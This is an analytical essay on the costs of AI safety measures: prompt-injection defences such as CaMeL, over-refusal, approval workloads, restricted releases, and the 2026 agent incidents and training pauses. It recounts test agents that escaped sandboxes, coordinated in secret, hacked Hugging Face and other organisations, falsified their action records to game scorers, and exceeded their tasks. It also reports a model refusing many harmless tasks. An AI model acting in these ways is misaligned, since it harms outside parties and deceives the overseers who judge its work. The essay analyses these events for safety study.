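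Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tools among several agents, with one agent giving instructions to the rest. Protecting each agent separately turned out to be insufficient. One agent could read a web page and include some of its text in a message to a second agent, which would treat the whole message as a trusted instruction. They fixed this by making agents send instructions and outside data through separate channels, and the stricter version blocked every attack:

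| Model | Harmless tasks completed, unprotected | Harmless tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

CaMeL reduced the usefulness of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models that most needed protection, by about two-thirds. GPT-5.5 lost much less, but it gained nothing on this test because no attack had succeeded against it without CaMeL. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safe without CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people found successful attacks on every frontier model they tried.

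On a second benchmark, made up of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only eight points. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the loss tends to shrink as models improve. This is plausible because CaMeL depends so much on planning, but they tested only five models and the trend is uneven. They also ran CaMeL without any policies about who may receive data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with those policies on and off. Without the policies, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one model. Turning them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks.

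Most of the failures on harmless tasks happened because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. Suppose the supplier's email refers the chemist to an attached price list. An ordinary agent would open the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. Letting the second model send the planner a short description of what it has read would help, but it would also give outsiders a way to influence the planner again. Even a restricted description is hard to get right, as *Twin Agent* (2026) points out, because the reading model must compress a lot of material without knowing which small part the planner needs. Rearranging the agents can recover some of the lost usefulness, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds a limit to how much. It suggests that future work look for a safe way to relax the restrictions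 on particular pieces of data.

Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

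They report that their design keeps up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance. This means the protected system completed 62 of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, but it had five attempts at each and needed only one success. On the first attempt it completed 31, or 28 per cent. A user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt, and for some tasks, such as sending an email, several attempts are worse than one.

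The same caution applies to the finding that protection improved a small open model's score from 24.4 to 29.0 per cent. The protected model had three attempts, and with one it would have scored about 22 per cent by the same method of counting.

Protection also requires more computation. CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text for the median AgentDojo task, according to its paper. Foerster and colleagues' version for operating computers used 1.9 times as much text as the unprotected agent. A similar system that consulted the planner again at every step used almost 30 times as much.

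Better designs may reduce these losses considerably. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security from a later system, RANDORI, with no loss of usefulness compared with an unprotected agent. If other researchers confirm this on harder tasks, it will show that most of CaMeL's loss of usefulness came from its early design.

### Harmless requests refused

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 scored only 69.1 per cent without protection because it refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. It refused 52 of the 97, though nobody had planted hostile text in them. That count presumably includes tasks that it refused in only some of the set-ups, because it completed 67 of the 97 when unprotected. On the 45 tasks it never refused, its unprotected score was 91.1 per cent.

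They suspect that the model detected features of a well-known security benchmark and refused more often as a result. If so, ordinary users would encounter fewer refusals than the test suggests. Refusals also make models hard to compare, because a low score can mean either that a model couldn't do the tasks or that it refused them.

Some safety tests count excessive caution as an improvement. Huang and colleagues' examples of harmful requests include one for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. A model that refuses gets a better safety score, though a translator might have a good reason to ask. To tell how much safer a model has become, researchers therefore need to measure how often it refuses reasonable requests as well as how often it gives harmful answers.

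A chemist would find refusals a serious nuisance because legitimate questions about toxicity resemble dangerous ones. A model that refused one in fifty requests overall might refuse half of hers. She would probably switch to a less cautious model, and the developer would then lose a customer without making anyone safer.

### The price of asking a person

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an agent told to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Requiring approval for purchases would have prevented this. But the paper also lists the efficient use of people's time among the main benefits of agents, and every approval takes up some of the user's time.

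Suppose the chemist's agent takes 200 actions in a day and she spends 30 seconds approving each one, or 100 minutes in total. If software flags 5 per cent of the actions as risky and she reviews only those ten, she needs five minutes. This saving explains why companies want to filter approvals, and it illustrates Gwern's argument that slow human review creates pressure to remove it.

Her safety now depends on the flags. Suppose four of the 200 actions are harmful and the software flags three of them. She will never see the fourth. But reviewing all 200 can cause confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests begin to approve them without thinking. If she catches 60 per cent of the harmful actions when she reviews all 200, but 90 per cent of those she sees when she reviews only the ten flagged ones, she stops 2.4 of the four on average with full review and 2.7 with flagged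 review. If the software flags only two of the four, flagged review stops 1.8, which is worse than full review. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that more human approval doesn't always mean more safety. A company can't know which arrangement is better without measuring both how many harmful actions the software flags and how many the reviewer catches at each workload.

People grant an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it carry out every action without individual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening, which takes less time but works only if the user notices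 a mistake before it does damage. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so their habits may be a poor guide to what is sensible for an agent that spends money.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that any comparison of protected and unprotected agents should take human approvals into account. Studies such as the original CaMeL evaluation compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that no careful company would allow to act without approval. In their own tests on AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues required the unprotected agent to get approval for every consequential action, and the protected agent to get it only for actions that broke a security policy.

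With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the unprotected agent needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding basic security labels to the data reduced this to 32 with no loss in completed tasks. Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues designed to account for the policies when planning, needed about 17. At 30 seconds per approval, Prudentia would require about 8 minutes of human time, compared with 24 for the unprotected agent. The share of tasks completed with no approval rose from 24 per cent for the unprotected agent to 59 per cent for Prudentia.

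Part of the saving comes from combining approvals. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user once whether she trusts the email, instead of asking her to approve each job. But a user who trusts the wrong email has then approved everything in it. The policies also can't detect when an agent has simply misunderstood its task. They would have allowed the ticket to Japan if the agent had chosen it without reading anything suspicious.

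### Astra and the features OpenAI withheld

A company can also make a model safer by keeping some of its abilities from most users. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. It was stricter with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved its planned release.

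This loss of usefulness would hardly show in average scores on general benchmarks. Someone who uses Astra to write letters loses nothing, while a hospital's security engineer may lose the ability she wanted most, because finding a weakness in her own network takes the same skills as breaking into someone else's. Selecting trusted users reduces the loss for those selected, but large companies can probably prove who they are and what they need more easily than a small clinic can. The clinic may therefore have to wait for access while it remains exposed to attack.

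Astra's restricted release may be best compared with no release at all. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept the whole model private, restricting one set of features made everything else available sooner. OpenAI can also grant more access later, which is much easier than withdrawing an ability that customers have come to depend on. A developer can't withdraw an ability at all once people have downloaded the model and run it on their own computers.

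### When protection makes an agent more useful

Kolluri and colleagues also tested agents on simulated versions of the websites Reddit and GitLab. The agents had to post a comment or upvote a post despite hostile text meant to divert them. Protection increased the number of tasks completed in seven of eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the eighth. With o3-mini on Reddit, the share of tasks completed rose from 25 to 58 per cent. The hostile text often confused the unprotected agent, but Prudentia hid that text from its planner. Prudentia needed no approvals, while the unprotected agent needed one to four per task.

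These tasks suit the design unusually well, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. The design would also have less confusion to prevent on a website without hostile text. But many real tasks are like this, and agents do encounter hostile text on real websites. For such work, a company could adopt the protection for purely commercial reasons.

Reliability can similarly affect what people are willing to delegate. The chemist might let a protected agent order reagents overnight but insist on watching an unprotected one. The protected agent could then do more for her in a week, even if it completed fewer kinds of order. A benchmark that gives both agents the same tasks and the same freedom can't measure this gain, so it will tend to overstate how much protection reduces usefulness.

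The loss of usefulness is hardest to avoid when an agent has to learn from outside text what to do next. AgentDojo includes a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If an outsider has written some of those instructions, the agent can follow them and be hijacked, or ignore them and fail the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems all had trouble with cases like this, and suggests that such cases mark a limit of the whole approach. A person might recognise the suspicious instruction, so the choice is often between using a person's time and leaving the task unfinished. The loss will be greatest in open-ended work, where each discovery determines the next step, and companies want generalist agents largely for that kind of work.

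## The agent incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

In the summer of 2026, agents designed for open-ended work broke into computers that had nothing to do with their tasks. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a safety test, though nobody had told them to.

Most of the facts come from two reports of 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week of the attack. Two of the METR report's investigators came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to its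 models. They had over a thousand very long records of what the agents did and wrote, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

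The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which probably have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

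The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in that service. They got into Hugging Face with credentials that its users had left exposed online and through flaws in its software. About 700 agents joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, while its GPT-5.6 Sol model played a smaller part.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, collected passwords and keys for its internal systems, and copied four private code repositories. Dubach added up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account and got 17,613 actions. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

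Hugging Face noticed the breach first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, told the police, and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

By then, OpenAI's agents were attacking its own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI then stopped the test. Chance may also have helped end the attack, since many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

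OpenAI could have stopped the agents much sooner. In May, during training, agents were already leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board, and the staff decided to let the run continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the service, so they took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume two days later. The people leading that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

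### Other companies and other victims

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), three of its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI described a comparable mistake by an outside testing firm, Irregular. The firm told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a fictional target. The models did have access, and they reached a real domain that matched the target's invented name.

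Other incidents involved governments. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had broken into the government's national health system but had not compromised any sensitive information. Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*, which reported his statement, also described agents exceeding their tasks on American government sites. At the Department of Education, they found access keys for software developers but apparently collected only public data. They also took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and republished it elsewhere. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

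### Explanations that blame the agents' goals

METR's main finding is that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI would score them. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within four hours. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

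They therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were worried about, so they could have submitted the flag on the first evening and passed.

OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention, because a company could protect itself by keeping answers out of the agents' reach if they were mainly looking for answers, but agents trying to influence the scorer would target anything that might contain information about it.

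Either way, this is reward hacking, and OpenAI found that training had encouraged it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as the run went on.

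OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names three other causes: the agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. In one case, an agent about to run code on Hugging Face's system paused after writing that the user had asked it to attack the test target, not Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

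Bengio gives a more general explanation in his 11 September post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He blames both stages of training. Models pick up people's goals by imitating their text, and after reinforcement learning they behave as if rewards were still coming. Agents with overlapping goals then have a reason to cooperate. He says that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this process and imply nothing about consciousness. He expects such behaviour to become more serious as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

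OpenAI's records support what Bengio says about reinforcement learning, although a rising rate within one training run doesn't prove what caused it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour. There is less evidence for the role of imitation, which could explain opposite kinds of behaviour. It could also account for the agents that read the message board, wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, since people write that sort of thing too. Bengio has a stake in the answer, because his Scientist AI is meant to avoid training on rewards.

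### Explanations that blame the engineering

The companies also cite mistakes that had little to do with the agents' goals. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, let them share a service that didn't keep their activity separate, and left its monitoring of their written reasoning switched off during these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to attack computers outside their task. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

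A hundredfold reduction would be valuable, but it might not have been enough by itself. It would have cut the number of agents that joined the attack from 700 to seven, and a single agent found the 14 working credentials and shared them with the rest. But seven agents would have had much less help from one another than 700 did, so the real improvement could be more than a hundredfold.

The misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Irregular are fairly weak evidence against agency itself. When a model attacks a real computer because testers told it that its surroundings were simulated, it is following instructions based on false information. A human security tester could make the same mistake. At Hugging Face, by contrast, some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but decided that it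 served the goal.

If OpenAI had put the chemist's protein-structure predictor in the same flawed sandbox, it would have returned its predicted structures and stopped, and nobody would have learned about the flaws. The agents tried to get out because they were pursuing a goal, and they succeeded because the sandbox was poorly isolated. With perfect isolation, the same agents would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so the engineering explanation is also correct. The practical question is whether a company can isolate agents well enough.

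The evidence since July is not encouraging. In September, after two months of work on security, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all the services that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

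### What the companies stopped

The companies responded with a series of restrictions between July and October:

| Start, in 2026 | Restriction | What it limited | How long it lasted | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | Autonomy | Lifted in stages, with many Astra runs still paused on 18 August | Delayed research |
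| Summer | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Growth in intelligence and autonomy | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| Summer | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses its riskier reinforcement learning | Growth in intelligence and autonomy | Several weeks for the training | Unknown |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | Autonomy, and growth in intelligence | 11 days | Unknown |
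| Late September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Autonomy available to customers | Nearly two months until a newer version | A missed October release |
| 1 October | OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access | Autonomy during training | No fixed end | Unknown |

The first restriction was the most direct because it took away the agents' means of acting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack.

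The pause in reinforcement learning, by contrast, left existing models as capable as before but stopped OpenAI from improving the next ones by the method that seems to have encouraged the cheating. OpenAI announced it on 18 August. Smaller training runs continued, and the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the largest one restarted on 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

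OpenAI published one figure for the continuing overhead of its new precautions, estimating that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the models being monitored. If a group of agents needs 1,000 processors, monitoring them takes about 200 more. This overhead is a safety tax, but a company can add monitoring without making the agents any less capable.

The length of OpenAI's September pause depends on which start date is used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, ending on 1 October, which puts the start at 20 September. The model reached the chatbot that day, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that model's training run first and announced the wider pause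 on 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

A few days later, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Both faults become more serious when nobody is checking each step, so OpenAI was holding back the model for failing in the area where it was expected to improve most, handling tasks without human help.

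The companies restricted what agents could reach, slowed the training of new models, and kept one model off the market. These are probably the easiest restrictions to impose quickly, and they are also the easiest to reverse. None of them limited generality. Nobody replaced a general model with a set of narrow ones or removed a subject from a model's training.

### What has resumed

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It now trains them without internet access and says it will keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards. Bengio and colleagues had recommended taking this restriction seriously, warning that internet access was no small concession. But the restriction applies only to models in training, and customers' agents can still use the internet.

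The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

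On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 per cent on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. At the same time, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

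Now that the new model is out, shelving GPT-6.1 looks like a small loss, since customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a better model. It is harder to tell whether the delay made them safer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the documents the new model produces follow users' directions more closely, but gives no figure for how often the model exceeds its authority, the problem that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

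### How much the case supports

The incidents did little lasting damage, as far as anyone has reported. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected, and the government sites apparently lost nothing secret. People could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening, so this was not a full loss of control. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated scorers.

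But the harm was small partly because the agents had a trivial goal. They had enough access to Hugging Face's systems to do much worse, but they used it to look for clues about a test score. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face detected the attack a week before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents, which suggests that a developer could also be slow to notice agents with a more harmful aim. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, added that it might be the last such warning people get.

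The case is better evidence that what makes generalist agents useful also makes them hard to contain. In May, an OpenAI agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents for it. The next day, another agent that needed the same file searched the web and then used a stranger's exposed credential to look for it on Hugging Face. The chemist would want her agent to search hard for a missing file, but not to use somebody else's password. Both actions require the same persistence and much the same skill, and they differ only in whether the agent has permission.

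OpenAI faces this problem throughout its training. It rewards persistence because long tasks need it, and teaches agents to work together because that makes them faster. It also acknowledges that users often want agents to find shortcuts. It now plans to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken and asking for help or stopping. That could reduce the danger without making the agents narrower, though an agent that stops too readily would be less useful on hard problems.

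A program that could only examine the software in front of it would have avoided some of this, because it would simply have failed the 198 tasks. Restricting the agents to one subject would have helped less. Almost everything they did was hacking, so a specialist hacking agent with the same freedom to choose its methods could have caused the same damage. The case is therefore stronger evidence for limiting agents' freedom to act than for limiting how many subjects they know about.

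The pauses also weaken the claim that competition makes any restriction impossible. Two leading rivals slowed part of their work within weeks of each other, and OpenAI gave up a planned release while competing with Anthropic for business customers. Still, the companies chose the restrictions themselves, kept selling their existing agents, and ended the training pauses within weeks. The pauses show that a company can stop briefly after an embarrassing failure, which is much easier than giving up a profitable kind of system for years. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as the technology develops.

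## The precautionary principle and the objections to it

OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had attacked another company. People who appeal to the precautionary principle want restrictions earlier, before anyone has shown that a catastrophe is likely. But governments and campaigners have written several versions of the principle, and these lead to very different policies. The chemist could keep her generalist agent under the mildest version, but might lose both it and her structure predictor under the strictest.

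### Three versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures.

The principle adopted at Rio rules out lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, but a government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the damage would be minor. The delegates had pollution in mind, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A minister could not refuse to require cheap activity logs for agents just because nobody had proved that agents would escape control, though she could refuse to ban agents because a ban would cost too much.

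In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the principle. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), published by the environmental network that helped convene the meeting, gives their statement in full. They dropped the words "serious or irreversible" and called for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof, which SEHN took to mean vouching that the activity is harmless. The participants thought existing law gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove the damage. They wanted companies, governments and individual scientists to take the new approach to "all human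 endeavors".

The third version came from officials who had to use the principle. The European Union had banned exports of British beef to limit the spread of BSE, or mad cow disease, while the danger to people was still uncertain. In 1998, the European Court of Justice upheld the ban, ruling that the authorities could act before the reality and seriousness of the risk were fully apparent. The member states then asked for guidelines, and the European Commission responded in part with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

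Under these guidelines, someone first has to identify a potentially dangerous effect. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as they can. The principle applies if they still can't determine the risk with enough certainty. A minority of scientists can be enough to raise the alarm, provided they are credible and reputable. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and they may decide to do nothing. If they act, they can choose anything from a research grant or a public warning to a total ban, subject to five tests:

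- Proportionality: the measure should fit the level of protection that society has chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. Officials should look for less restrictive measures that protect people equally well, and consider replacing the product with a safer one. A ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- Non-discrimination: officials should treat comparable situations alike, wherever a product comes from.
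- Consistency: the measure should resemble those already taken in similar fields where the science is complete.
- Costs and benefits: officials should compare action with inaction, over the short and the long term, and give health more weight than money.
- Review: the measure stays in force while the evidence is incomplete and the risk seems too high, and research has to continue in the meantime. It ends when knowledge improves, not necessarily on a fixed date.

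European law already required the makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives to show that their products were safe before selling them. The European Commission called this one way of applying the principle but refused to make it a general rule. For other products, officials would decide case by case who had to produce the evidence.

| Version | Trigger | Remedy | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
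| Rio, 1992 | Threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | No delaying cost-effective measures because of uncertainty | Not specified |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures | On the proponent of the activity |
| European Commission, 2000 | An identified danger that scientists have evaluated but can't determine with enough certainty | Anything from no action to a ban, subject to the five tests | On the producer where the law requires approval, otherwise case by case |

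### The premises of Bengio's argument

Bengio and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies to AI agents because a catastrophe caused by them would be extremely severe and its likelihood is very hard to establish. They point out that scientists have already applied the principle to research that makes pathogens more dangerous and to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. For AI, they think it means evaluating risks carefully before taking them and not experimenting in potentially catastrophic ways. They want research to move toward safer systems that, ideally, keep the benefits.

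To justify Bengio and colleagues' conclusion, the danger has to be more than a bare possibility, as well as severe and poorly understood. They point out that nobody has proved their scenarios impossible, but most imaginable disasters can't be proved impossible. Their account of how training produces bad goals is better support, and the incidents of 2026 have since added to that support.

The argument also assumes that moving to safer systems would reduce the danger, which it might not do if less careful developers kept building agents. It assumes, too, that the lost benefits would be tolerable and that the restrictions would not cause a comparable catastrophe. People who agree about how severe the danger is can still disagree about any of these assumptions.

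The claim that the likelihood is unknown is also in some tension with the surveys cited in the same passage, in which many researchers put it above 10 per cent. Anyone who trusts that figure hardly needs a special principle for uncertainty.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose generalist agents would bring society benefits worth 100, narrow systems would bring 60, and doing without both would bring 0. A catastrophe would wipe out the benefits and leave society at −10,000. If *p* is the chance that generalist agents cause one, their expected value is

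100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* = 100 − 10,100*p*

If narrow systems carry no risk, they are worth 60. The two options have equal expected value when *p* is 40/10,100, or about 0.40 per cent, and at any higher *p* society should choose narrow systems. If narrow systems carry a risk of 0.1 per cent, their expected value falls to 49.94, and the break-even point for agents rises to about 0.50 per cent.

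The gap between the two risks is about 0.4 percentage points in both cases, which is roughly the extra benefit of agents (40) divided by the loss from a catastrophe (10,000). The choice therefore depends on the safety tax and on how much risk the narrower system removes, which can be much less than the total risk of agents. If riskless narrow systems were worth 90 instead of 60, society should prefer them once the agents' risk passed about 0.10 per cent. If they were worth only 20, the threshold would be about 0.79 per cent.

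A risk of 10 per cent is about 25 times the break-even point and would give agents an expected value of −910. A risk of one in 10,000 would give them an expected value of 99, far better than narrow systems. (The surveys asked about machines more capable than people, so their answers don't apply directly to today's agents.) People who accept either estimate can decide by ordinary expected value. The precautionary principle is most useful to someone who can't say whether the risk is above or below the break-even point.

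Such a person could follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. If narrow systems carry no risk, their worst outcome is 60, against −10,000 for agents and 0 for doing nothing. Maximin therefore favours narrow systems, as Bengio would. But if narrow systems carry any risk of catastrophe, even one in a billion, their worst outcome is also −10,000, and maximin favours doing nothing.

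Doing nothing could also lead to catastrophe, such as a pandemic that better tools would have stopped. If that outcome is also valued at −10,000, all three options tie. A common way to break such ties is to compare the second-worst outcomes, which here are 100, 60 and 0. The rule then selects generalist agents, whatever their risk, even though it is meant to be extremely cautious and these agents prompted the original concern.

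### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and several earlier articles. He argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. Strict drug approval protects patients from unknown side effects, but some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A principle that forbids anything that could cause serious harm until someone has proved it safe would forbid building generalist agents, settling for narrower systems, and doing without both. It would also forbid adopting the principle itself, since regulation can cause serious harm too.

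Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. New and vivid dangers come to mind easily, losses feel worse than missed gains, and many people assume nature is benign. Someone who has just read about the attack on Hugging Face will think of what agents might do next, while a cancer patient may think of the drug agents might have found.

He was criticizing versions like Wingspread's. He considered versions like Rio's sensible but close to truisms, and he later defended special precautions against catastrophic risks. The Wingspread participants did ask decision makers to examine every alternative, including no action. But if only the proponent of an activity has to prove anything, nobody has to show that doing nothing is safe. The pandemic in the example would be just as deadly even though no company had proposed it.

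### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied that maximin is reasonable, but only under certain conditions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he took three conditions from John Rawls: the decision makers have little reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes under consideration must be realistic, so that nobody can block a policy by imagining an absurd outcome.

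These conditions prevent the worst results of the worked example. If people know that narrow systems carry a 0.1 per cent risk, they should use that probability. Nor should they give up all of the 60 for fear of a one-in-a-billion event. But the conditions may well hold for the choice between agents and safe narrow systems. People would be sure of 60, and they might not care enough about another 40 to risk extinction for it.

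Much of the disagreement is about whether they would care. Aguirre expects better tools to bring most of the benefits, which makes the extra 40 fairly unimportant. People who expect generalist agents to cure ageing think the cautious option gives up nearly all the benefits. Gardiner's conditions also require narrow systems to be safe from realistic catastrophes. A drug-discovery model has proposed thousands of toxic molecules, so misuse needs a separate answer, even though a structure predictor is not going to take over the world.

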